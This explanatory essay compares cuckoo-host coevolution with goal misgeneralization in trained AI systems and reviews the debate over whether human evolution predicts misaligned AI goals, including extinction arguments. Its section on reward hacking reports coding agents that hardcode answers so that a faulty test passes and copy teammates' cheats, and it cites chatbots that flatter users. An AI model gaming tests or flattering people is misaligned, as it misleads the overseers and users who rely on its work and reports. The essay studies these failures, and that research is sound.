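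Field studies of brood parasitism rarely try to separate these possibilities. The review *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* says they measure the costs and benefits to both sides very well but do not measure specific cognitive functions. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, adds that the neural and cognitive mechanisms hosts use to tell foreign eggs or chicks from their own are unknown. Researchers could look for a reward by testing whether parents learn a new action that gives them access to a begging chick.

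### Rejecting eggs, and why it can be a mistake

Many hosts stop the cuckoo before it hatches. They learn what their own eggs look like and throw out any that differ, or abandon the nest. This defence seems to have evolved in response to parasites, since songbirds that are unsuitable hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely or never reject strange eggs.

Cuckoos have responded by evolving eggs that resemble those of their hosts, so a host that tries to remove the cuckoo's egg may remove one of its own. Davies and colleagues calculated the effect of this risk on reed warblers, which lay four eggs on average. They assumed that a warbler trying to reject a well-matched egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time. Even when it picks the right one, it breaks an average of half an egg of its own. The table shows how many chicks of its own the warbler can expect to raise.

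| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 4 | 0 |
| Tries to reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Trying to reject cuckoo eggs is the better policy for a warbler only if cuckoos lay in more than 19% of nests. Across Britain they lay in about 6%, and at that rate a warbler that always accepts averages 3.76 eggs, while one that tries to reject averages 3.49. A pair that ends up with a cuckoo loses everything in that nest, but accepting was still the best policy without better information. The rarer error may be worth risking, as it may be for people who cannot tell whether they will meet a stranger again.

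Reed warblers adjust their defences to the risk of cuckoo parasitism. They rejected 3% of well-matched model eggs when they had not seen a cuckoo, but 56% after researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Their defences also weakened as parasitism became rarer. At Wicken Fen in England, the share of reed warbler nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, found that the share of pairs rejecting poorly matched eggs fell from 61% to 11% over the same period. Davies had already calculated from the first decade of this decline that rejection was falling too fast for genetic change to explain, so individual birds were probably adjusting their defences.

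Some hosts' acceptance of foreign eggs is harder to explain by the risk of rejecting their own by mistake. The dunnock lays plain blue eggs and accepts the cuckoo's brown, spotted ones, although cuckoos use its nests about as often as those of species that reject foreign eggs. Davies suggests that such hosts may not have had enough time to evolve a defence, or that acceptance may be the best they can do. For example, some birds' bills are too small to remove a thick-shelled egg, so they could reject it only by abandoning the whole nest. A bird that receives a foreign egg in its first breeding attempt may also learn it as one of its own and accept such eggs for life. In Spain, great spotted cuckoos sometimes destroy the broods of magpies that reject cuckoo eggs. Davies expects that both explanations are true of some species.

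### How long a defence takes to evolve

Comparing old and new hosts gives the best evidence that some birds just need more time to evolve defenses. Brown-headed cowbirds, which are also brood parasites, spread across North America over the last two centuries as people cleared forests for farming. Grassland and scrub birds (the old hosts) had lived with them for much longer than forest birds (the new hosts). Davies reports that old hosts reject cowbird eggs more strongly than new hosts do, even after accounting for how many young they lose to a cowbird. Among old hosts, but not new ones, the species that lose the most young also reject the most.

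Mathematical models give estimates of how long hosts take to evolve egg rejection. In one cited by *An Experimental Test of Defenses Against Avian Brood Parasitism* (2021), rejection evolves within 97 years if parasites lay in half of all nests, but takes 1,974 years if they lay in 2%. In another calculation, for a North American flycatcher with 19% of its nests parasitized, the share of birds that reject parasite eggs rises from 5% to 95% in about a hundred generations.

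The same study tested a recent host, the red wattlebird of eastern Australia. The Pacific koel, a large cuckoo whose chicks kill all the host's young, had been laying in its nests for 38 to 86 years in Sydney and 8 to 33 years in Canberra. The researchers put a model egg in each nest, either a spotted one resembling the host's own or a plain blue one, and waited at least five days to see whether the birds removed it. Wattlebirds removed few or none at either site. The magpie-lark and the noisy friarbird, which koels have used as hosts for longer, removed many, although koels now rarely use their nests in these areas.

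Time may not be the only reason for the difference. Koel and wattlebird eggs look so similar that wattlebirds trying to reject koel eggs might throw out their own, and koels often lay at the wrong time, which reduces the harm they do. Learned defences can appear sooner than evolved ones. In Sydney, where koels used 24% of nests, wattlebirds were more aggressive towards a stuffed koel than towards a stuffed nest predator or a harmless parrot.

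A host species can quickly start rejecting more eggs without evolving a new defence. Common cuckoos began laying eggs in the nests of azure-winged magpies in Japan about 40 years ago, and rejection rose sharply within a few decades. According to *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*, researchers think the magpies already had the ability to reject eggs and learned when to use it. Such abilities can persist where the parasites that selected for them are absent. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports that red-billed leiothrix, small songbirds that people introduced to places without cuckoos, still reject almost all foreign eggs on the first day.

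### Deserting the chick

Hosts that are good at rejecting foreign eggs often still feed a foreign chick. The zoologist Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognize chicks would be too dangerous for hosts of the common cuckoo. If a pair's first nest contained only a cuckoo, they would learn that their young look like cuckoos and reject their own chicks in every later brood. Accepting any chick in the nest would work better than learning to recognize them.

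Grim doubts that this explains most cases, because first-time breeders in many species already reject foreign eggs, which suggests that they don't need to learn from a first brood. Grim proposes instead that a good defence against eggs weakens selection for a defence against chicks. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and the hosts remove nine out of ten cuckoo eggs, only 2% of nests hold a cuckoo chick.

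Superb fairy-wrens in Australia fit this account. They remove only about 11% of poorly matched model eggs, according to *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*, but they do desert cuckoo chicks. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003), Langmore, Hunt and Kilner found that fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which only occasionally lays in their nests. The fairy-wrens never deserted a brood of several chicks of their own, but they do sometimes abandon a lone one. Experienced females are better at telling their own lone chick from a cuckoo. Fairy-wrens desert less in years without cuckoos, when desertion could only be a mistake.

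Grim describes videos of parent gerygones, small Australian songbirds, picking up live cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throwing them out of the nest, which can save the rest of the brood. These cases show that songbirds can evolve to stop caring for a begging chick, but not that a reed warbler could do so now.

A host's defence may not work for long. The desertion rate is probably lower for Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo because its chick resembles a fairy-wren chick. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) concludes that this resemblance evolved because fairy-wrens reject chicks that look or sound wrong.

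### Evolutionary traps

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines an evolutionary trap as a situation in which a sudden human change to the environment breaks the link between a cue and the outcome that normally followed it, so that animals relying on the cue survive or reproduce less well. The cue can guide any decision, including where to live, what to eat and when to breed. In the most severe traps, animals prefer the option that gives them the lowest fitness (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019).

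Solar panels that attract egg-laying insects are an unintended evolutionary trap. Panels that attract more insects do not produce more panels, so if the insects evolved to avoid them, the panels would not become harder to recognize. By contrast, a cuckoo that fools its hosts leaves more offspring, so each improvement in the hosts' defences favours cuckoos that can get past it. Insects that survive long enough to adapt to solar panels could be safe from them for good, while a cuckoo's host may have to keep adapting. A trap can still be the more immediate danger, because a population may go extinct before it adapts.

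Sudden environmental change and exploitation by another species can also occur together. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) applies the concept of an evolutionary trap to invasive species. Native animals may escape these traps by learning or evolving. Land clearance suddenly exposed North American forest birds to the eggs of cowbirds, which had already evolved to exploit other songbirds.

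## Trained AI systems in unfamiliar social settings

Researchers can train an AI system as often as they like, changing one feature of its surroundings to see what it does, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the reed warbler. But they still have to work out why a system does badly in a new setting, just as biologists have to work out why a warbler feeds a cuckoo. The system may be pursuing the wrong goal, lacking a skill, or copying the agents around it.

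These systems were trained by gradient descent rather than evolved. Gradient descent makes many small changes to one network's parameters so that it scores better on a training objective. The game-playing agents in the earlier experiments learned from rewards that engineers had written. Language models first learn to predict text and then learn from feedback on their answers. Selection did not act on a population of inner reward functions in either case, so these systems can show goal misgeneralization but not reward misgeneralization in the strict sense. The payoffs of a laboratory game usually played no part in a language model's training, so a low payoff is not the same as a low score on its training objective.

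### The coin and the wrong partner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It could still play the game, but it had learned to go right instead of to the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

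In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent usually collected all the keys, including extras that earned it nothing, before opening the remaining chests.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept following a partner that visited spheres in the wrong order, in a task nobody had designed to produce a failure. In training, the expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. The agent never earned a reward simply for following, but imitation became its misgeneralized goal. An agent that has only met good partners might also be unable to recognize a bad one, although this agent could see its penalties. Its developers suggested training it with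 a wider range of partners.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent whose own actions changed its environment. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent could not recover.

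A language model can pick up a wrong goal from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, an older model, ten arithmetic exercises in which the computer first asked the user for two unknown values. When they asked it to compute 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

Researchers chose most of these cases to show that the failure is possible. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, such examples give little information about how common the failure is.

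### Rare cases and how to find them

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured when the failure occurs by training a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. If it is somewhere else in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the reward it could have had, so training that gets within 1% of the best possible score may produce this mouse. For the same reason, rare environments have little influence on the best reward function in the optimal-reward framework.

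The researchers varied the share of mazes that could expose the wrong goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training kept producing corner-seeking mice until the share reached about 10%. These mice were good at reaching the corner, so their failure was not due to a lack of skill. In another version, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved results in CoinRun. The necessary share therefore seems to depend on the task.

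Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried a remedy based on regret:

regret = best reward possible in this maze − reward the agent obtained

A second program finds mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so it is soon trained on many of these. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible in any mix of the available mazes.

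Every regret-based method tested prevented the failure in the corner task, even when only 1% of mazes exposed it. The most advanced method, when given the exact best possible reward, worked in all three games at every share of revealing mazes above zero. But the methods could fail when revealing mazes were very rare or absent, unless the second program could create new ones. In a game with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it relied on an inaccurate estimate of the best possible reward.

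A similar remedy for a social agent would require training it on games with free riders, larger groups and other unfamiliar conditions. It would also require a reliable measure of how well the agent could have done in each game, which is hard to get when its partners are learning too.

### Goals from earlier training

Many AI systems are trained in several stages, each with its own objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of earlier objectives after later training. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some were trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and others on one goal and then a second. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 combinations, many of which it had never seen.

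Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, then tested the scores on choices they had held back. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After training on a second goal, agents still tended to pursue features of their first, even when the second did not share them. If both goals were red, for example, an agent learned to value red more strongly and the new shape less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent pursued.

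Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it is hard to predict which feature of a goal an agent will learn.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that could answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. At first, the model used each character about half the time. After the researchers rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, the model always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on those labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same.

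The model still had the knowledge it needed, so it did not fail for lack of skill. Of the cases here, this one is closest to natural selection, because training mainly changed how often the model used each of two existing policies. The result shows that success in training can hide or even cause failure elsewhere. But the researchers had put both policies in the model, so the result does not show that ordinary models contain policies like these.

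### Language models and the size of the stakes

Researchers now often test language models in the games that economists use with people. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models each play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, in which players had to keep their penalties low. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

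The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, like switching from dollars to cents. They also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. In the table, a negative effect means that models cooperated more after being told they were selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Effect of "cooperative" instruction, smallest two scales | Effect at larger scales |
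|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

Han and colleagues compared these results with an evolutionary model in which 100 players copy one another's strategies. Players are more likely to copy someone who has done better, especially if the difference in payoffs is large. When the stakes are tiny, copying is nearly random and several strategies coexist. As the stakes rise, players who always defect take over.

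The pooled data from the language models showed the opposite trend. From a multiplier of 0.25 upwards, constant defectors made up 45–100% of the evolving population, but only 26–31% of the language models' games looked most like constant defection. The opposite trend came mainly from GPT and Grok. Grok mostly defected at very small stakes and mostly cooperated at normal ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose.

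A social preference left over from training could explain why the models defected less than the evolving players. But the simple kind, with a fixed weight on the partner's payoff, cannot explain why their behaviour changed with the stakes. If every payoff becomes ten times larger, the total reward from each option does too, so the better option stays the same. A liking for cooperation that did not depend on payoffs would matter less as the stakes rose, so cooperation should fall, but Grok cooperated more when the stakes were higher.

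At least part of the result seems to be a failure to understand the game, since all five models cooperated more at the smallest stakes when told they were selfish. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models process fractions, differences in the companies' training, and parts of the story that do not change with the stakes. In the Arabic and Chinese versions, the instructions also told players to maximize a reward even though the numbers were penalties. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and it gives no good evidence of a misgeneralized goal. The evolutionary model is also an odd standard for these players, since none of them copied a more successful player during the experiment.

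### Familiar words and changing partners

Some models' cooperation seems to depend on the names of the actions. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", all four models tested switched to an inconsistent mixture of the two. People also respond to the name of a game, but a player that cared only about its own and its partner's payoffs would have no reason to change its choice. These models were probably reacting to a familiar word or a familiar game.

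High cooperation with strangers is hard to interpret in language models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%, Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Phi rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen and Gemma's cooperation might resemble human generosity that has outlived the repeated dealings that made it useful. It is equally possible that the models failed to infer why changing partners mattered, or recognized a game in which writers usually praise cooperation.

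Training has a large influence on how models play. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference in cooperation between models. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size or reasoning ability. A single average level of cooperation for AI models is therefore uninformative.

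### What further training does to cooperation

Cooperative habits can disappear when a model learns from a game's payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models, each on its own payoff alone, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing goods. They labeled the Prisoner's Dilemma actions A and B so that the models would not simply recognize the game. The models began with cooperative tendencies, but training made them greedy in all three games, and their average payoffs settled at the low level that greedy players get.

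Each model learned to pursue its new reward, and the result was bad for both players, as in any unsolved social dilemma. The cause was therefore neither a failure to learn nor a goal carried into the wrong setting. Some of an agent's earlier goals survived the second stage of training in Brown and Young's mazes, but the cooperative tendencies here did not, perhaps because the new reward worked directly against them.

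Greedy models trained in this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training, because it kept cooperating too readily. GPT-OSS-120B resembles the cooperative agent that moves into a population of defectors, but the experiment does not show why it cooperated. It was using little reasoning, so it may have failed to notice the exploitation.

Piche and colleagues also tried a training method that accounts for how an opponent learns. It encourages actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well, and discourages them when the agent has done badly. Agents trained this way cooperated with each other but punished greed. A new opponent learning to play against one of them moved towards cooperation instead of exploiting it. The researchers also had agents play against earlier versions of themselves to keep them from relying too much on one partner's habits.

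### One cooperator in a mixed team

A language model can take notes during a game and change its behaviour, unlike the fixed agents tested with unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in new versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules. In OpenCleanup, players pick up two tools in a certain order and use the combination on the waste in the river. Only seven of the sixteen combinations work, and players have to find out what each one does. In OpenHarvest, the colour and ripeness of an apple determine its value and how quickly it grows back.

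Five agents played five trials with the same map and rules. They could not talk to one another or see one another's scores. Eight models first played in teams of five copies of the same model.

Most models improved after the first trial as they discovered the rules, but this did not solve the social dilemmas. In OpenCleanup, the cleaning was usually left to fewer and fewer agents. Some agents wrote in their notes that they could harvest while others cleaned. In teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, total cleaning then fell, and so did everyone's earnings. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agents credited harvesting for apples that grew because of the cleaning. This looks more like poor reasoning about cause and effect than a misgeneralized goal, though a player who understands the game perfectly also has an incentive to free ride.

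No team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial in OpenHarvest. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept theirs alive longest because they learned to wait for apples to grow back.

The researchers then made up teams of five different models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most cooperative member, and the two games turned out very differently for it:

| | OpenCleanup | OpenHarvest |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude did | Took on a growing share of the cleaning | Stopped leaving apples to grow back |
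| What happened to the shared resource | The river stayed clean enough to grow apples | The orchard was soon empty |
| Claude's own earnings | Far below those in a team of its copies | Down to about the level of the other models |

In OpenCleanup's mixed-model team, DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude kept cleaning even after it detected that one of its partners never did. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

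Claude gave up part of its own earnings to provide this public good, but that does not make its behaviour a mistake. That depends on what it would have earned in the same team if it had stopped cleaning. The others might have started, or the apples might have stopped growing and left everyone with nothing. In the second case, even a player interested only in its own apples might sensibly clean. Guo and colleagues did not replace Claude with a more selfish agent, so their results show that it earned less than it would have in a better team, but not whether it could have earned more by acting differently in this one.

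In OpenHarvest, Claude changed its strategy once it noticed that "apples held back mostly go to others", as it wrote in its notes. This is nearly the opposite of misgeneralization, because the agent gave up a cooperative habit when the habit no longer benefited it. The difference between the games also helps explain the two outcomes, because one hard-working cleaner can produce apples for a whole team, while one patient harvester cannot stop four others from emptying an orchard.

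Each model played only three hidden set-ups of each game, and the mixed teams used the same three. The pattern might change with other rules or other partners.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Partners can also change what an agent does when there is no shared resource. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that write code. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing the expected answer into its code.

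Agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did.

Further experiments with the same model separated some of the possible reasons:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
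|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No examples, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat with no label and no such statement | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted at first but later reversed and penalized | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 96% |

Seeing an example of cheating was enough to make most agents cheat, which suggests imitation. The example may also have shown them a way to pass, since no honest solution could pass every test. Telling agents that passing code would be accepted increased cheating even without an example, so they seem to have taken acceptance as a form of permission. Vaid found that many agents said this in their written reasoning.

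A misgeneralized goal is another possible explanation. A model rewarded in training for passing tests might try to get its work accepted even when that breaks the rules. But such a goal would not easily explain why 68% still copied a cheat after reading that its author had been penalized. The copying was also not a failure of skill, because the agents got the faulty test to pass.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

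Models also differed greatly here. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it contained one. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 17% and 58% of the time, respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the version and the task.

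Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round on Vaid's instructions, and all the work was unlabelled. The share of other agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%.

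The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, so any change in behavior came from the text the agents had read. In a separate test, agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

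## The argument from human evolution to AI training

Some AI researchers see human evolution as a precedent for goal misgeneralization. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people want food, company and love, and many choose to have few children or none. These researchers argue that an AI trained for one goal may likewise pursue another. Critics reply that evolution and AI training work too differently for the comparison to mean much.

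### Inner alignment and proxy alignment

Many of the terms in this debate come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. AI training is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that score well. The network it produces may also become an optimizer, for example by learning to plan, and would then have its own objective, which no programmer wrote.

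Inner alignment means that the network's objective matches the training objective, and outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "inner alignment" only to networks that are optimizers, but others often apply it to any trained system that competently pursues a goal.

They summarize the problem in a formula, given here in simpler notation:

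best *θ* = argmax over *θ* of 𝔼[*B*(*π*)], where *π* = argmax over policies of 𝔼[*M*(policy, given *θ*)]

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *B* for the training objective and *M* for the network's own objective. The network picks the policy *π* that does best on *M*, and training then scores that policy on *B*. The formula never compares *M* with *B* directly. The optimal-reward formula has the same structure, because it scores a reward function only by the fitness of the lives it leads to.

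Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that wants to reach doors and one that wants to reach red things behave identically until they enter a building with blue doors and red furniture. Sometimes the training environment contains enough information to tell two goals apart, but selecting on behaviour doesn't separate them. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes with the light. The delay shows that the reward is for the light and not for pressing the button. But an agent that likes pressing the button presses it just as often as one that likes the light, so both get the same score.

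Proxy alignment occurs when a network pursues a proxy for the training objective and does well in training because the two are correlated there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot trained to keep floors clean. If it values sweeping dusty floors, it will clean well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. If it values having dust in its vacuum cleaner, it will clean well until it finds that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

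The argument for expecting proxies in AI training resembles the argument for why evolution produced rewards other than fitness. Pain leads a child to avoid stubbing a toe without having to work out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work that out first.

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate these ideas. They present it only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such failures can happen. They do not expect it to survive close scrutiny and base their case on other arguments.

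### The argument in full

Other writers give human evolution more weight. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution selected our ancestors for fitness.
2. It produced people with other motives.
3. In new conditions, those motives parted from fitness.
4. AI training resembles evolution in the relevant respects.
5. Therefore, a trained AI's goals may part from its training objective in new conditions.

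Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest recent case in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and expand on it in an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. They expect a superintelligent AI to want things that seem pointless to us, and human extinction to follow as a side effect.

The argument's first example is the squirrel, which hoards nuts without any plan to survive the winter and reproduce. Such a plan would require a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved one. An urge to hide nuts was much easier to evolve. Human taste has a similar history. Genes could easily connect the taste of sugar to pleasure but could not easily give our ancestors a concept of nutrition, and the tastiest foods people can now make are unhealthy.

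Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works much like evolution, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour right away. They cite chatbots that flatter their users, even some who are losing touch with reality. Training often rewarded flattery, and the chatbots seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter.

Another argument applies even to an AI that plans far ahead instead of following crude urges. The training data fit "do what really helps people" and "do what makes people say you helped" equally well, so the AI could learn the wrong goal.

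A small difference between a motive and the training objective can also grow. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that our ancestors' enjoyment of sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily and became a serious problem only after people invented fast food. He expects an AI's helpfulness to break down similarly once the AI has far more options.

The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarizes the book's core claim as the idea that knowing how selection or training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. For example, nobody could easily have predicted from human evolution that people would want ice cream or contraception. But if a mind's goals are that hard to predict, the human case alone cannot establish that an AI's goals will be disastrous, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that only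 a small share of possible goals would be good for people.

Kaj Sotala, a critic of the argument, accepts a weak version, that an AI's behaviour may shift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but rejects a strong version, that human history shows the shift will be catastrophic by default. Most of the objections count more against the strong version than the weak one.

### Whether evolution selected for fitness

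Sotala's main objection, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), is that selection favours particular traits in particular places, and fitness measures how strongly. A change in circumstances can reverse which trait is favoured. Bacteria may gain from producing a toxin and its antidote in one situation, and from saving the energy in another. Social preferences reverse similarly in Alger's fishing model, where selection favours mild spite at the lake and altruism in teamwork.

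On this view, evolution never trained people towards a single goal that they then abandoned, whereas engineers who train a network to classify pictures reward the same thing throughout training. Sotala concludes that if the analogy holds at all, AIs should be much more likely than people to do what they were selected to do.

Defenders of the argument reply that the demands of AI training can also shift. When a program learns Go by playing against other learning programs, a tactic may win early on and fail once its opponents learn to counter it. Sotala answers that such a program is still rewarded for winning, whatever tactics that takes, whereas evolution gave people many motives, including the wish for children, rather than the single conscious goal of having surviving offspring.

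Language model training lies somewhere between these pictures. It has several stages, which reward predicting text, pleasing human judges and passing tests. Brown and Young's maze agents kept pursuing features of an earlier goal after training on a new one, so a language model may also carry motives from one stage into the next.

The argument also works without a single target, as long as there are broad motives that lead to new actions when circumstances change. People have always feared disease and wanted to protect those they love, but they became able to eradicate smallpox only in recent centuries. Sotala finds this example reassuring. People in the distant past would not have understood vaccines, but they would have understood the motive and probably cheered the doctors. An AI that carried its motives into new situations in the same way might do things its designers never imagined but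 would still approve of, provided it had acquired a good motive.

### Whether people have parted from fitness

The claim that people have motives other than fitness is much less controversial. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares observes that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. Yudkowsky points out in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that nobody had thought of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so evolution could hardly have relied on people understanding it.

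Jacob Cannell disputes that these motives have failed, arguing in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that they have been a spectacular success. Cannell estimates that humans have over 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. Humans multiplied even though contraception is thousands of years old. Cannell also notes that some people seem to pursue descendants deliberately, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines. If intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilizations built by other animals. Cannell concedes that this evidence is biased, because nobody could discuss the question if our own species had died out.

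One critic replied to Cannell with an example of two genes. Animals that carry gene A have slightly more offspring than others, but each copy of A slightly lowers the number of offspring that every member of the species has. Gene B has the opposite effects. Selection within the species spreads A and eliminates B, even if the species shrinks as a result. If carriers of A have 1% more offspring than non-carriers per generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles about every 70 generations.

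This is a social dilemma in which A corresponds to defection. It shows that the size of a population does not measure what selection within it favours. Population growth also cannot show that people's motives still serve their fitness, because farming and medicine would have raised the numbers of people with many different motives. The test is whether somebody with other motives would leave more descendants under the same conditions. Critics of Cannell think the answer is obviously yes, since many people could have more children and knowingly choose not to.

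In a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell answers that most individuals in most species fail to maximize their genes' share of the next generation. In many species, few reproduce at all. But an animal that competes for mates and loses may still have motives that serve fitness well, so its failure differs from that of a person who could have had children and preferred not to.

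Selection may eventually correct the mismatch. If people who want large families have more children and pass on whatever causes that wish, it will become more common. This would take many generations, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Human Values Are Contingent* that developers of superintelligence would not get unlimited attempts.

Katja Grace goes further than Cannell in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, describing people as "weirdly aligned with natural selection". Grace means selection in a broad sense, which favours whatever tends to exist, with or without genes. By that standard, a person who founds a lasting institution may also count as a success. But the broader the definition of success, the less it shows about whether a specific training objective would survive.

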